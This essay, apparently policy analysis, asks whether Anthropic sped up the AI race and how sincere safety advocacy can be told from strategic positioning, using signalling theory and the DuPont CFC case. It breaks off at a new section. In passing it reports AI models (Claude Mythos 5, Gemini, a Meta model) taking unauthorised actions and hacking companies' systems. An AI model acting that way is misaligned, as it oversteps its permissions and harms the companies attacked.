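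In *Core views*, Anthropic gives four reasons for doing safety research on the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, some safety methods work only on large models, researchers need to see how methods change with scale, and only large models can provide convincing evidence that large models are dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It says it generally doesn't publish its capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, deploying it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

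Some people who spoke to Anthropic's leaders understood them to be promising more than this. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern Branwen, who talked to Amodei in October 2022, both thought afterward that Anthropic would not release models that advanced the frontier. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said the model beat its peers on most common tests. By 2026 the company was leading the field for months at a time.

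Critics say Anthropic broke a promise to hold back, or gave a misleading impression that it would, which helped it raise money and recruit staff. Some employees have answered that holding back was the strategy at the time and never a commitment. Others pointed out that Claude 3 Opus was only about as good as models OpenAI had released the year before, so it hardly advanced the frontier.

On the text alone, Anthropic has the better case, because *Core views* promises thoughtfulness about demonstrating new capabilities but does not promise to stay behind competitors. But someone who read it in 2023 would probably not have expected what Anthropic had become by 2026. According to Vox, a pitch deck that leaked in 2023 already told investors that Anthropic's models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". In a reply that thezvi reprints, Amodei now says that the race to the top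 is "hugely more effective" if the company practicing it is "at the frontier", and calls this a lesson he has learned repeatedly. If he learned it after 2022, his earlier listeners may have understood him correctly.

Holding back the first Claude may not have slowed the race. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders decided to launch ChatGPT within weeks after rumours spread inside the company that Anthropic was building a chatbot. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 anyway, so the rumour probably brought the commercial boom forward by months, not years. Still, this is the clearest known case of Anthropic's existence making a rival hurry, and it happened while Anthropic was holding Claude back.

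### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk founded xAI in 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board. He told jurors that OpenAI had been a nonprofit because he worried about safety and about companies like Google controlling AI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* notes that xAI was for-profit from the start and that his rocket company, SpaceX, has since acquired it. When he launched xAI, Musk argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible would want to preserve humanity. Whatever he intended, xAI added a well-funded competitor to the race and has so far done very little for safety, receiving an F in the AI Safety Index three years after its launch.

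Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company planned to make a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing before then, so that commercial pressure wouldn't rush the work. This partly answers the objection, because rivals have no product to respond to. But the company also said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and it competes with other developers for researchers, chips and money. With nothing on the market, it also has few ways to win customers from careless rivals or show regulators what a careful release looks like. Its plan therefore adds less pressure to the race than Anthropic's, but gives up much of the influence that is supposed to justify entering.

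People who had left OpenAI founded all three later entrants. They might have started laboratories anyway, but the history suggests that a safety-minded entrant can add more competitors to the race when its staff stop trusting it and leave to found their own companies.

Anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leaders can also make the case for entering. Suppose one more laboratory would make the race more dangerous, and ten groups are considering starting one, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it would help. The chance that at least one of them enters is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A group in this position should take seriously that other careful people have looked at the same opportunity and stayed out.

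### Was powerful AI coming anyway?

The objection to entering the race is that it could make AI arrive years earlier. That could happen even though Altman was probably right in 2015 that nobody could stop AI for good.

Hao's history suggests that OpenAI sped up the race considerably. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders also turned down researchers who wanted more resources for language models. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague goal before ChatGPT proved that the work could make money.

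The evidence that OpenAI sped up the race is limited. Google already had a capable chatbot that it chose not to release widely, and falling hardware costs would have made large models attractive to someone. Critics who think OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by several years are guessing at the size of the effect, though OpenAI does seem to have made it arrive sooner.

The claim that AI was coming anyway is more convincing for Anthropic than for OpenAI, and more convincing still for xAI, because each entered later. By 2021 anyone could read the papers on scaling and GPT-3, and by 2023 companies across the industry were copying ChatGPT. The claim is slightly awkward for Anthropic, though, because its founders wrote several of those papers.

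### What has a place at the frontier bought?

Defenders can point to safety research on models that few others could train, to safety frameworks that most large developers now have, and to laws that Anthropic helped pass. Amodei also argues that limiting the Mythos-class models to a small group of partners for several months let many companies repair their systems before powerful hacking tools became widely available. Only a leading developer can provide this sort of benefit, and a less careful one with the same model might have released it immediately.

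Most of the other benefits don't clearly require being in the lead. thezvi argues that a company can run a race to the top from second place or a tie for first, and says Amodei admits this. The spread of safety frameworks supports this argument. Anthropic published the first one, which became its most widely copied practice, when it was behind and GPT-4 was still the leading model. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators much faster, in 2026, but by then the Hugging Face attack had frightened everyone, which may explain the speed.

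The argument that safety researchers need to join the race to get access to frontier models may also be getting weaker. METR now studies Anthropic's models from inside the company without building its own. Outsiders can do this only if developers let them in, and a careful developer is more likely to do so. This supports having at least one careful company near the frontier, but it is a weaker reason to add more.

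Perhaps the most important benefit would come if making AI safe turned out to be impossible. In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that its role would then be to gather the evidence, sound the alarm and help the world to stop, and that it should act as if this might be the case until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Amodei's call for pacing is a mild alarm of this kind, and governments and rivals took it more seriously than they took most outside campaigners. A full alarm would be much harder to raise, because Anthropic would have to tell its shareholders that its product should not exist, after committing hundreds of billions of dollars to the computing power needed to build it.

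### How much speed has Anthropic added?

A company that is behind doesn't advance the frontier directly. For about a year after GPT-4 appeared, the best available model would have been about as good without Anthropic. Anthropic's absence would have made more difference in 2026. By Amodei's account, the company was several months ahead in February, before it held back its Mythos-class models. GPT-6 Astra challenged its lead in September, but by late October, after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Zvi judged that it was clearly ahead again.

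These are the judgements of a chief executive and a blogger, and which model ranks first can depend on the test. But they are consistent with Amodei's remark that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader changes within a year and its lead is never very long, removing one company would directly delay progress at the frontier by a few months at most.

Anthropic's effect on its rivals' pace could be much larger than the effect of its own lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic is now in front half the time, by an average of three months. Without it, the frontier would be 1.5 months behind on average if nothing else changed. But Anthropic has been selling Claude for about 45 months, and even a small change in its rivals' pace would add up over that time.

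| Rivals' pace since March 2023 if Anthropic had not existed | Frontier in December 2026 compared with today |
|---|---|
| 5% faster | About 1 month ahead |
| Unchanged | 1.5 months behind |
| 10% slower | 6 months behind |
| 25% slower | About 13 months behind |

Any of these rows is possible. Without Anthropic, rivals would have felt less pressure and might have worked more slowly, as the ChatGPT rumour suggests. But many of Anthropic's researchers would presumably have worked for OpenAI or Google, and its investors would have put some of their money elsewhere. Google alone had supplied about $400 million of the $1.45 billion Anthropic had raised by July 2023, according to Vox, and could have spent that money on its own models.

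The true figure is probably between the second and third rows, but there is little evidence for this. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and by that standard losing six months matters a lot.

His argument about the 2023 pause is a partial reply. If early months were nearly useless for alignment research because the models were too simple, losing some of them did little harm, provided researchers still have as much time to study the dangerous models later. But legislatures and the public also need time, and they work at the same speed however capable the models are. California took about nineteen months to go from introducing SB 1047 to signing SB 53. A race that reaches dangerous capabilities six months sooner leaves six months less for that kind of work.

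### Which facts would change the estimate?

Nobody can rerun the past five years without Anthropic, and comparing it with other companies doesn't help much because they were all reacting to each other. What would have happened without Anthropic also depends on what its founders would have done instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made the company more careful or helped it build GPT-4 sooner.

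Some of the relevant evidence exists, mostly in company files. Launch schedules and board papers from OpenAI and Google would show how often they moved a date because of Anthropic. The Musk lawsuit revealed this kind of evidence about DeepMind, which OpenAI's founders repeatedly cited in emails as the reason to hire faster and spend more. If similar papers from 2023 to 2026 rarely mentioned Anthropic, the objection that it sped up the race would be much weaker.

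Data on job offers would also help show whether Anthropic's founding sped up the race. If most of its capabilities researchers turned down a similar job at another frontier developer, the founding mainly moved talent between developers. If many of them would otherwise have worked in universities or outside AI, it added talent to the race. Investors' records could be used in the same way to find out whether Anthropic's funding would otherwise have gone to other frontier developers.

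The best evidence that Anthropic's participation in the race has helped safety would be a safety method that began at Anthropic, that rivals now use, and that nobody else was close to finding. Equally useful work by outside researchers with access to other companies' models would weaken the case.

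## How can sincere advocacy be told from strategic positioning?

Rivals and governments have to guess at Dario Amodei's motives when they decide how far to rely on his promises, though those motives don't determine whether Anthropic sped up the race. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, reports that some in Silicon Valley see a safety-minded leader, while others see a "doomer" who wants to shape AI to his liking and shut out the competition. Either kind of person would warn about AI and ask for rules, so doing these things doesn't show which view is right.

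An advocate is sincere if it would give up something for safety even without a reward, and strategic if it supports safety only to the extent that it benefits from doing so. To tell them apart, an observer has to find something a sincere advocate would do and a strategic one wouldn't.

### When words carry information

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can be informative, but only to the extent that the speaker and the listener want similar things.

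Suppose a laboratory knows how dangerous its next model is on a scale from 0 to 100. The government thinks every level is equally likely and wants rules as strict as the danger deserves. The laboratory wants them 10 points stricter, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals more. If the government believed whatever number the laboratory reported, the laboratory would exaggerate, so the government can't take the number literally.

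The government can still believe a vaguer message. If the laboratory says only whether the danger is above or below 30, the government sets the strictness at 65 or 15, the middle of each range, and the laboratory has no reason to lie. Once the laboratory wants rules 25 or more points stricter than the government does, no message is believable. A laboratory that wants weaker rules has the same problem in reverse. A warning from a competitor is therefore informative if the competitor's interests are fairly close to the public's, and much of the argument about motives concerns how close they are.

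### When an act reveals a motive

Michael Spence's 1973 model of costly signals deals with employers who can't see how able an applicant is. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that an employer can offer a higher wage to people with a certain level of education. If that education is sufficiently more costly for less able applicants, applicants sort themselves by ability, because only the more able ones will get it.

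A company's action on safety shows sincerity only if it would cost a sincere company less than the benefit of being believed and a strategic company more than that benefit. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a company, in recruits, customers and goodwill from regulators. If a precaution costs a sincere company 6 and a strategic one 14, only the sincere company takes it. If it costs both of them 6, both take it, and an observer can't tell which is sincere.

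A delay might cost a sincere company less because it values the safety itself. If the delay loses 14 in revenue, the net cost is only 6 to a company that values the extra safety at 8. Outside evaluators can also separate companies, because they are a minor nuisance to a company with nothing to hide but could expose one that ignores its own safety rules. Openness to evaluators may therefore reveal more than a sacrifice that is equally hard for every company.

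How much a company spends on safety advocacy is a poor guide to its motive, because it may expect a good return on the money. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) points out that in signalling theory, rational agents only take actions that they expect to benefit them overall. Economists have used the theory to explain both lavish advertising and corporate social responsibility.

Real companies rarely sort themselves perfectly, and Bayes' rule shows how much to learn from an imperfect signal. Start with a 50 per cent belief that a company is sincere. If 80 per cent of sincere companies and 60 per cent of strategic ones would take some precaution, then after seeing it the belief should be

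0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57 per cent.

| Sincere companies that would act | Strategic companies that would act | Belief if the company acts | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

A company may behave differently depending on how confident it is that its rival's safety advocacy is sincere. In the assurance game, a company acts responsibly only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If it treats sincerity as a guide to future conduct, it will cut corners when it is 57 per cent confident that its rival is sincere, but act responsibly when it is 89 per cent confident.

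### Costly signals in AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, applies these ideas to AI. It uses a broader definition than Spence's, which includes statements that become expensive only if the speaker breaks them. It describes four types:

- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test models.
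- Sunk costs are paid at the start, as with large investments in testing facilities.
- Installment costs keep falling due in the future, as with continuing verification or accounting for the chips in a data centre.
- Reducible costs are paid up front but can be recovered later, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

A CSET report describes Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude as an installment cost, because the company gave up future revenue that it couldn't recover. The report describes OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a published account of the model's risks, as a less successful signal, because the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so her praise for its rival is more persuasive than most.

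Later work is more pessimistic about what such signals can prove. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two problems that also seem to apply to companies.

The first problem is a power shift. A sacrifice that would deter a strategic actor today may look small beside what it could gain from very powerful AI, so the actor can behave well until then. In the earlier example, if the benefit of being believed rises from 10 to 20, a strategic company will accept a loss of 14, and the precaution no longer distinguishes it from a sincere one. The other problem is a type shift, in which new people take over the company or the same people start to want different things as they get closer to power. An honest signal sent in 2022 may therefore be weak evidence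 about the same company in 2027.

Patell and Guest suggest "foreclosure guarantees", acts that make the feared behaviour very difficult or impossible. They note that reassurance can be partial, since a small increase in an adversary's confidence may be enough to prevent a war.

To show sincerity, a cost also has to be visible and hard to imitate. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on greenwashing, treats refitting a factory as a costly signal and publishing a net-zero pledge as a costless one. A safety framework that doesn't require the company to do anything is more like the pledge.

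### Six tests

These ideas suggest six tests for a company's safety advocacy. None is decisive, because a patient strategic company could pass any of them.

| Test | Question | How a strategic company might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Would this have been a bad deal for a company that cared only about profit? | Publicity repays the cost |
| Bindingness | What does the company lose if it goes back on its word? | It keeps the right to revise its own policy |
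| Outside verification | Can someone the company doesn't control see what it did? | It chooses a friendly evaluator |
| Timing | Did it act before an incident, a law or a share sale gave it another reason to? | It builds a reputation years in advance |
| Private and public conduct | Does it ask lawmakers for what it asks for in public? | It says nothing in private |
| Safety against profit | What did it choose when it couldn't have both? | It gives up a small profit now for a larger one later |

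The last test is the most direct, but suitable cases are rare, and the company itself is usually the source. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He was about to close a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, he held the model back for nearly a week of extra tests, and the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Amodei called the decision painful. It was a good decision, but the delay was short and the results favored release, so the case doesn't show what he would have done if the tests had gone badly.

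### Anthropic and the defence department

Anthropic faced a much harsher conflict between principle and profit in February 2026, when it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In October 2025, Amodei had been advertising the company's closeness to the US government, including a $200 million defence contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*.

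Citing Axios, Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* says that the department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours. It also says that OpenAI's terms left broad room for military use, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence of what a contract contains.

Reports differ on when the designation took effect. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, still described it as a threat on 6 March. He reports that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute until a memo by Amodei leaked on 4 March. In it, Amodei attacked OpenAI and called Trump a petty dictator. He apologised the next day and said the memo didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". Drew (2026), in *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump’s DoD*, reports that by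 9 March Anthropic was preparing to sue over the designation.

Anthropic's refusal does well on most of the tests. The department confirmed the refusal by retaliating, and confirmation from a hostile customer is more credible than confirmation from a friendly evaluator. Anthropic's listing was still nine months away. The company risked both the contract and some of its business with defence companies. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, said he didn't want Lockheed Martin using Claude to design weapons for him, though he didn't mind Boeing using it for commercial jets.

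The leaked memo also suggests Amodei's private views were, if anything, stronger than his public ones. The evidence is imperfect, since Albergotti thinks anyone could have predicted the leak.

Anthropic also gained from its stand. Supporters chalked encouraging messages outside its headquarters, and the stand presumably appealed to many engineers. Still, few companies interested only in profit would have taken it, and it is probably the best evidence that Anthropic will risk a lot of money for a principle. But the principle concerned what a government may do with AI, so the stand is much weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would slow its own development if that meant losing the race.

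### The stock-market listing and the six-week delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its valuation reached $2 trillion that day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the details of the six-week delay to pre-training, and the shares rose.

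Reports differ on how much the shares rose. WPXI reports a gain of $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, to close at $106.45. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, cites a CNBC figure of about 9 per cent. WPXI's figures imply that the shares started the day at $91.88, and a 9 per cent rise would have taken them only to about $100. The CNBC figure is therefore probably from earlier the same day, and 15.9 per cent is the better number for the whole day.

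If Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the close, it had gained about $180 billion in a day. At the summer's rate of $65 billion a year, its entire revenue for six weeks would be about $7.5 billion. On those figures, the delay seems to fail the cost test.

Investors already knew about most of the delay from the October prospectus, so it can't explain much of the share-price jump on 30 November. They may have liked the rest of the essay, OpenAI's statement on the same day, or the prospect of rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals. AI shares had also been selling off, so the rise may partly have been a rebound. Anthropic's motive should be judged by what it expected when it chose the delay, and in October it couldn't have counted on such a reward.

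Other companies can now see that caution needn't hurt a share price. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock 2023) examines how a signal changes once people know how they benefit from it. If delays win praise and raise share prices, strategic companies will start to announce them too, and a delay will reveal less about a company's motive. More delays would still be good for anyone who wants a slower race.

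The listing also gave Anthropic a reason to sound cautious beforehand. In a September column for Townhall, a conservative website, Erick Erickson objected that Amodei asked for audits, which a large company can easily afford, but didn't mention product liability, which could have cost Anthropic a lot. Checking whether a proposal leaves out something expensive for the company behind it is a sensible test, but Amodei's November principles keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, so the criticism is out of date. Erickson says that Claude wrote nearly all of the column, including its conclusion that the campaign looks like regulatory capture, which suggests that Anthropic hasn't trained its model to defend the company in every case.

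Anthropic's commitment to its mission has a weak legal basis. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, so the public can't enforce the mission in court. The mission can also conflict with the business. In the October prospectus, Anthropic discloses a delay for the sake of security but, on Zvi's reading, also treats slow progress in automating research as a risk to investors.

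A listed company has to make safety decisions in front of its shareholders. Anthropic's first safety measure after its listing coincided with a large rise in its share price, so it is little evidence of what the company would do if investors objected. A delay that Anthropic kept to while its shares were falling would be much stronger evidence.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk

OpenAI gave up an important release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so soon after the Hugging Face attack and during an emergency pause, when a strategic company would probably have done the same. Although the decision deserves credit, it should change an observer's view of OpenAI's motives only slightly, like the precaution that 60 per cent of strategic companies would take.

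Anthropic's training pause in August has the same weakness, because it followed two incidents reported in July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

OpenAI does worse at matching its private conduct to its public statements. Altman asked for AI regulation in 2023 while his company was asking European officials to weaken theirs, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 a year later. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI also used legal threats to pressure supporters of SB 53. Anthropic's conduct doesn't fully match its statements either. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the company was circulating its weak draft bill in September, the same month that Amodei called for pacing.

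OpenAI's position may have changed since then. When Altman proposed common limits on superintelligence in November, he wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", as Gupta reports. People are usually easier to believe when they argue against their own inclinations. Still, the proposal did not bind OpenAI, because it left the limits to be set later. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company also told reporters that it had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, but outsiders cannot tell how serious those discussions were.

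Google's conduct offers a useful comparison for judging openness. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced three similar break-ins on 30 July. KTVU lists both disclosures among the year's incidents. Anthropic was more open than Google, but it disclosed its break-ins nine days after OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face attack, when staying silent had become riskier.

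Delaying a Muse model presumably hurt Meta, which is trying to catch up. But Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while arguing against a shared slowdown, and an example of one company holding back its own model supports that argument. One of Meta's models had also hacked another company's systems that summer. Outsiders don't know the original release date or how long the delay lasted. Meta's delay is about as credible as Anthropic's would be if Anthropic had announced it only in an essay and not in a prospectus.

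Timing is the strongest evidence that Elon Musk's warnings are sincere. He signed an open letter on the risks of AI in January 2015, eight years before he founded xAI, so it is hard to argue that he invented his fears to protect the company. He also supported SB 1047, which would probably have covered xAI. But most of his warnings required no sacrifice from him, and xAI's safety framework doesn't require a decision when a model crosses a danger threshold. His fears are probably genuine, but they have been a very poor predictor of how carefully his company behaves.

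### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, after Anthropic's draft bill leaked, the campaigner Nathan Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Amodei replied at length. thezvi reprints much of the exchange and praises Amodei for engaging, though he doesn't agree with all of it.

Calvin listed nine things that counted against Anthropic:

1. It has its own team designing chips.
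2. It has signed deals for $500 billion worth of computing power.
3. Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks.
4. It spends massive amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research.
5. It dropped its promise to pause alone.
6. It wrote a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law, with nothing binding on models it uses internally.
7. It told Congress that Claude's hacking was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back.
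8. It commented, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place".
9. It circulated a draft bill that would override important state laws.

Amodei answered with acts from the past year that he said had been good for safety and costly for Anthropic:

1. It supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
2. Its filters against biological weapons drive away legitimate users.
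3. It held back its Mythos-class models from February to June.
4. He called in June for governments to be able to block model releases.
5. It risked the company's future in the February dispute.
6. It supports export controls on chips, against the wishes of partners on whom it depends.
7. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.
8. It publishes long, detailed reports on the risks of its models.

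According to thezvi, Amodei also cited a recent contribution of 5 per cent in stock to a public benefit fund.

Amodei called Calvin's first four items ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and defended the fifth and sixth as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. thezvi thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, but doesn't see a nefarious scheme behind anything on Amodei's list.

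Many weak signals can together be strong evidence of sincerity if they are independent, but a company's acts of safety advocacy are unlikely to be. Suppose 80 per cent of sincere companies and 60 per cent of strategic ones would take each act. Seven independent acts would then raise a 50 per cent belief that a company is sincere to 88 per cent, almost as much as the single strong signal did. But a company that has decided to build a reputation for safety would support a popular bill, publish long reports and write essays as parts of one plan, so an observer should count them almost as a single act.

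Some of Amodei's examples are much better evidence of sincerity than others. Holding back the Mythos-class models and keeping strict biological filters both lost Anthropic customers, and competitors took advantage of the filters. Support for export controls is more ambiguous evidence, because the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. The claim about a stronger SB 53 depends on private conversations that Amodei hasn't made public.

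Calvin's first four items don't reveal much about motive either. A sincere company that believed it could make the race safer by leading it would also buy chips and automate research. The items are better evidence against that strategy than against the people who follow it. His last three are more revealing because they concern what Anthropic told lawmakers and how it behaved when its interests were at stake. The remark about second place is hard to reconcile with a footnote in the November essay, where Amodei writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

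A deeper problem is that Amodei and Calvin each chose their own examples. If safety and profit conflicted in 20 of Anthropic's decisions last year, and the company chose safety in nine, Amodei could draw his examples from those nine and Calvin from the other eleven. A fair test would record such decisions as they come up, before anyone knows whether they will make the company look good. Embedded evaluators could keep that record.

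### Why there may be no clean answer

Most people have more than one motive. Amodei writes that he began as a biologist who wanted to find treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family, and that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, well before he had a company to promote. He also wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, and presumably wants Anthropic to succeed. Holding a model back for cyber defenders may serve all of these aims, and there may be no fact about which one was the real reason.

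People within a company disagree. When OpenAI announced in 2019 that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, Amodei led the research team that had built it, but the policy team under Jack Clark decided to withhold it, according to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Similarly, thezvi suspects that the weak draft bill reflects the priorities of Anthropic's policy staff more than those of its chief executive. Outsiders see only the result of these arguments, and a company's behaviour can change because the balance of power inside it has shifted, without anyone having lied.

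People also tend to believe what is convenient for them. Someone whose company leads the race has an incentive to look for arguments for leading it, and may be fully convinced by them. Signalling theory helps little here because it assumes that actors know their own motives.

Observers can at least check whether a company's views have moved toward its interests or against them. Anthropic has come to believe that it can influence others more from a leading position and that it shouldn't promise to pause alone, and both changes suit a leading company. But on government power, it has moved against its interests. In 2024 it asked California to drop most enforcement that would take place before any harm occurred, and two years later Amodei was asking for regulators who could block Anthropic's releases. If Anthropic's views had only moved in profitable directions, that would be a worse sign about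 its sincerity than any single act on Calvin's list.

Even a sincere advocate can do harm, or care about one danger and neglect others. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic has focused on future catastrophes at the expense of addressing harm from current models. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says Anthropic is now dropping the "veneer of safety" it used to market itself. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press, in a story the Los Angeles Times republished, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the military systems that already help to kill people. Both criticisms could be right even if Anthropic and OpenAI meant every warning they gave.

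Rosenstock warns against assuming that a misleading signal must come from a sender with bad intentions. Observers who assume this can't question what a company's statement shows without accusing someone of lying. A report can also mislead because its authors are overconfident or its readers misunderstand it. If critics said so more often, companies might take criticism less personally.

### When does motive matter?

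Motive hardly matters when outsiders can see what a company does and make it comply. If a law requires a company to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build its successor, and inspectors can check the dates, a cynical company waits as long as a sincere one. The same is true of extra security for model weights. Lawmakers who are unsure of a company's motives can write rules that work whether or not it is sincere.

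Sincerity matters much more when a company has discretion. In an example with invented numbers, a sincere company would keep a costly voluntary promise 90 per cent of the time and a strategic one would keep it 20 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks a company is 57 per cent likely to be sincere should then expect a 60 per cent chance that it keeps the promise. Someone who thinks it is 89 per cent likely to be sincere should expect an 82 per cent chance. An enforceable rule that nearly all companies obey would achieve higher compliance than in either case, without anyone having to settle the companies' motives first.

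AI companies will unavoidably have some discretion. Anthropic alone currently decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from its 14-day wait. A company that finds something alarming in an unreleased model decides how quickly to tell the government. Ministers who ask laboratories for advice need to know which way it is likely to be slanted. If the power shift that Patell and Guest describe ever comes, a company with far more capable AI than anyone else may be hard to compel, so its motives could matter more than any law.

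Motive also matters to people deciding where to work. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post critical of Anthropic, advises employees and applicants to treat the company more like a normal frontier laboratory than a mission-first safety organisation. Engineers who join because of the mission are relying on the company to follow it in future decisions.

A regulator could also learn about companies' motives by inviting them to make their voluntary promises binding, with fines for breaking them and an inspector whom the company doesn't choose. A company that fully intends to keep its promises should lose little by accepting, while one that wants to keep its options open would lose a lot. Refusal wouldn't prove bad faith, because even a sincere company might hesitate to give this government more power over it after the export-control order that forced Anthropic to withdraw its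 best models in June. But a sincere company should be able to say which court or agency it would trust instead.

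## What makes a competitor's advocacy effective?

Whether a competitor is sincere or self-interested does not determine whether its advocacy changes what rivals do. Four older cases, two from the chemical industry and two from the Cold War, include both successes and failures, so they can be used to check the usual explanations for success, such as a comfortable lead or a recent accident.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

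Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, promised to stop making them if credible research showed that they posed a significant threat. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont meanwhile campaigned against restrictions.

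The first attempt to limit CFCs hurt American producers. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in aerosols, other consumer companies followed, and the US government then restricted them. European governments didn't, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in CFC use. The public had also lost interest once CFC spray cans were gone.

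British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a review which found that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. Management agreed that production should stay at existing levels, and that September DuPont publicly supported international limits.

Science, substitutes and profit all contributed to DuPont's decision, but none explains it alone. Steed and McFarland used models and assumptions much like those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization, and researchers still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole. DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s, but dropped the research because customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs were available. Profit explains more, because the main CFCs earned little, while the substitutes would sell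 for 5 to 10 times as much and few companies could make them. But DuPont could earn that money only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. Steed also expected strict American rules if the industry did nothing, and DuPont preferred an international treaty that would bind its European rivals too.

New science mattered more in 1988. On 4 March that year, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in the Greenpeace report *Du Pont*). Later that month an expert panel reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the company had made its commercial choice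 two years earlier.

DuPont's European rivals suspected that it had made a breakthrough in CFC substitutes, and at first accepted only limits that left room for growth. But they could profit from substitutes too. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required CFC production to fall by half by 2000 and restricted CFC trade with countries that did not join. In 1990 governments changed the target to a complete phase-out by the same date, and rich countries agreed to help poorer ones pay for it. According to the business school INSEAD (2026), DuPont's decision contributed to the healing of the ozone layer, which scientists documented 30 years later.

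DuPont's support made strong rules easier to pass, but the company couldn't stop them from becoming stricter than it wanted. It had wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, and the United States eventually set a deadline of 1995. Congress also taxed DuPont's windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes. Electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that needed no CFC-like chemical.

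### Responsible Care

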